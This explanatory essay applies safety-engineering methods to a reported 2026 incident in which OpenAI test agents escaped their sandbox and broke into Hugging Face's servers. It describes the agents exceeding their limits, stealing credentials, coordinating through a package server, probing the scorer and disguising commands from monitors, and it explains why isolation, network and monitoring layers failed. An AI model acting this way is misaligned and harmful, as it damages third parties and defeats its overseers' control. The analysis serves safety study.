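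The disagreement is partly about timing, since Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate. It also depends on how the estimate is used. In the uplift illustration, assuming 100 attempts a year instead of ten makes the added risk ten times higher, and no red-team test could establish which figure is right. The safeguards remove four-fifths of the added risk in both cases, so, as with LOPA, the calculation is more trustworthy for comparing two designs than for predicting how often harm will occur.

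A developer can also calculate how quickly it must respond to stay within a given limit. To keep the share of attempts that finish during an outage below 1%, it would have to restore the safeguard within about nine days if the standard deviation is 1, and within three if it is 1.5. A ten-day repair misses both deadlines, so a developer that cannot work faster should restrict access while it prepares the fix.

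## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: detection after the harm

A novice may need months to turn a jailbreak into a weapon, which gives a developer time to respond, but AI agents can do harm within hours. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began to stop its agents on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut them off.

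Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so the account of OpenAI's alerts and decisions is largely the company's own. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, did help check key findings, though.

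### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models. The main models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent.

The tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages. The unsolved 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

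The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to compute the answers, but reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

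The main events were as follows, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 exposed access tokens of Hugging Face users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives up internal secrets |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
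| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July because it counts the agents' preparations on other systems as part of the attack.

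OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

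### Safeguards that were absent, failed or late

Seven safeguards could have prevented the attack or cut it short:

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Absent |
| Standard instructions and review of risky commands | Keep agents within their task | Absent |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Flag misconduct | Apparently absent from this test |
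| Isolation | Separate agents from one another and from the host machine | Failed |
| Network limits | Keep agents off the internet | Failed |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to intrusions | Late |
| Human response | Stop the test | Failed in June, late in July |

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters to measure what the models could do without them. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objects to calling the agents "rogue" because people chose to disable those safeguards. That choice also matters for LOPA, because any risk reduction credited to the filters when customers use GPT-5.6 Sol does not apply to a test without them.

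Isolation and the network limits both depended on the package server, so they were not independent layers. Agents used the server to exchange messages and to reach the internet indirectly after the network controls had blocked a direct connection. An analyst who multiplied the two layers' failure probabilities would have counted the server twice.

Sharing discoveries weakened the layers further. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap in a given layer, and two layers stand in the way:

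- If the agents work alone, some agent has to find both gaps: 1,200 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.1%.
- If they share what they find, different agents can find the two gaps: 0.70 × 0.70, or about 49%.

The layers are independent in both cases. The risk is about 400 times higher because the agents combine their successes, which the usual multiplication leaves out. The figures are illustrative, but METR found that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

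The share of actions blocked would also have been a misleading measure of protection, because the minority that succeeded were enough to cause harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and said that most of them failed.

### A response slower than the attack

The demand on OpenAI's monitoring and response began at the latest when agents reached the internet on 8 July. The agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's server 76 hours later, so that was the time available to stop them. OpenAI began stopping the test after 281 hours, almost four times as long.

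The result is the same if we count from the start of the break-in on 11 July. The attack lasted less than two and a half days, but OpenAI's alert came on the ninth day, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the day after. A response that starts that late cannot prevent the attack, however reliable the detection is. In the formula for a late operator, the probability of being late is 1, so the PFD is also 1.

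The agents had moved on from Hugging Face to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their activity there set off the alert. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI's security monitoring might never have raised an alert about the attack.

The late response could still limit later harm. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems and took full control of a machine. The secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors, so another layer of protection was at risk. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message folders. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down the internal model family, though it found one more version running on 29 July.

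### Warnings before the attack

The delay of about nine days fairly measures the July response, but OpenAI had earlier opportunities to act. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server both as a message board and to reach the internet. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

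That alert came two weeks before the break-in, so there was plenty of time to respond. In the alarm calculation, this counts as a wrong decision rather than a late one, so faster detection would not have corrected it.

The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. This time the responders quickly took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to JFrog, the software's maker. The rebuilt server started on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet by another route 47 hours after the rebuild.

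The repair closed one gap but did not remove the behaviour. The internal model was trained while agents were already using the message board and the route to the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around their limits, and that this became more common as training went on. Undetected failures during training therefore probably made later attempts more frequent, an effect the LOPA formula does not include.

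For the same reason, stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. Stopping would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had used the pause to find out why agents kept leaving their sandbox, or had removed the impossible tasks. Removing those tasks would have reduced the demands on every layer, much as a stronger vessel does in a chemical plant.

### What Hugging Face's own detection achieved

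Hugging Face stopped the attack without help from OpenAI. The company uses language models to sort its security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff then cut off the agents, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

They did this after most of the damage. Measured from the first leak of secrets, the attack went as follows:

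| Hours | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 18 | They gain administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 37 | A private dataset of 731 MB reaches OpenAI's test environment |
| 44 | They copy private source code |
| 58 | Their last action, after Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 199 | The alert at OpenAI |

As with a gas leak, the harm grew with the response time. A response within 18 hours would have kept the agents from gaining wide administrator access, and one within 40 hours would have protected the source code.

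Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time. The break-in began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Even so, Hugging Face's detection deserves more credit than OpenAI's. It ended the attack, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. Nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone. One Hugging Face employee said the agents showed some caution, running every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

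An analyst doing a LOPA of OpenAI's test beforehand could not have counted Hugging Face's monitoring as a layer of protection. It was independent of OpenAI's own monitoring, but OpenAI could not check how well it worked, and Hugging Face had not agreed to act as a safeguard. The next target might have had no such monitoring.

### Delays in related incidents

OpenAI's agents were involved in several incidents in 2026, with very different delays:

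| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Affected company told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face through two users' accounts | 13 May | Partly by OpenAI by 26 August, further by an outsider in September | By 16 September |
| Takeover of the package server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | JFrog on 6 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face by 13 July, by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July |
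| Intrusion into OpenAI's own servers | 19 July | Same day | OpenAI itself |

The first row comes mainly from Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers in May. There is no evidence that the agents got in. He argues that noticing this at the time could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but OpenAI noticed related behaviour in May and June and the attack still happened.

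The delay was shortest for an intrusion into OpenAI's own servers, which its security tools monitored, and longest for activity on another company's site. A developer that sees only its own side of an attack needs either to record everything its agents send out or to rely on the people those agents reach to report it.

The worst delays may be longer than any in the table, because an incident that nobody has noticed has no detection date and cannot be included. Reuters also says that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

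### What one attack says about failure rates

A failure rate needs a number of demands as well as a number of failures, and OpenAI has not published how many comparable tests it ran. With one serious break-in, the estimate depends almost entirely on that missing number:

| Comparable tests | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.047 |
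| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Counting agents instead of tests does not solve the problem, because the agents did not fail independently. Most of the 700 attackers joined an attack that others had already begun, and without the message board there might have been no attack. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000 agents, the attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total, but that percentage is a better measure of the incident's size than of its probability.

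The rate would also change with the tasks. Nearly all the discussion came from the unsolved tasks, so a test without them could have a far lower rate, and a test of only hard tasks could have a higher rate.

One incident is still strong evidence on questions that don't depend on how many tests were run. It shows that isolation and the network limits could fail through the same server, and that an alert could reach the right people without stopping the test. It also gives a real response time to compare with the time available. An analyst who had assigned the two layers a combined failure probability of one in a million would have good reason to reject that figure, because a faulty calculation is a much more likely explanation than such a rare event.

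### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment and now runs risky code in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network control. Researchers are also extending the monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

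This rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the rule works as intended, the whole response takes about an hour, compared with the 76 hours available in July. But the response still depends on a person, like a tank alarm without an automatic shut-off. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the people on call do not respond.

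False alarms also create more work under the new rule. If the monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000 as a severe case, a test with 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alerts, which would take 15 hours to handle at 30 minutes each.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. With that much warning, the five and a half hours that responders needed on 19 July would have been fast enough. However, the company made this claim after studying the attack, which is like testing gas detectors on the same leaks used to decide where to put them. A better test would use kinds of misconduct that the monitor's developers had not seen.

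The monitor may also depend on records that agents can alter. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Agents also discussed the deception openly in the transcripts, which helps a monitor only as long as they keep writing such things down.

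The safeguards missing in July might have helped too. In early experiments, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for customers cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied to each agent separately, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. This would be a large improvement, but even seven might have been enough to cause harm, because a single agent found the 14 access tokens and passed them to the rest.

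In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed requiring safety cases before developers continue training the most capable models. The safety case for misuse assumed that people cause the harm after release. A safety case for training would have to show that the developer can stop its own agents before they reach anyone else. Some of the evidence could come from timed drills, in which staff plant a violation without warning the people on call and measure the time until the last agent stops.

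Outsiders would need to check such a case, because a developer has an interest in continuing to train. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine serious incidents and assess whether the planned countermeasures address the root causes.

### Analysing the whole control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the counterpart to CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, and is used before an accident happens. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and diagrams who controls what and what information each controller receives. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe, and then why someone might act that way. Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025, using a published sketch of a safety case for AI control as the example.

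In the Hugging Face incident, an important control action was stopping the test. STPA considers four ways in which it could go wrong:

- Nobody stops the test when it is dangerous, as on 27 June.
- Someone stops it in a way that causes harm, for instance by destroying evidence of what the agents have done.
- Someone stops it too late, as on 19 July.
- The stop ends too soon, as on 7 July, when tests resumed after a partial repair.

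In LOPA, the first and third would count toward the PFD of the human response. The fourth does not fit naturally, because LOPA counts a layer that has stopped an event as a success.

Missing information helps explain what happened. A team had noticed the message board in May and responders saw it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise its significance in early July. They approved a repair to the server without knowing how the agents were cooperating. A more reliable monitor would not have fixed this. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test.

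Before the attack, an analyst drawing this diagram might have shown the package server only as a source of software and missed the messages passing through it. STPA also produces a long list of possible causes without ranking them, and the timing calculation helps identify the most important ones. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, which would have fitted easily into the 76 hours available, but the alert took eleven and a half days.
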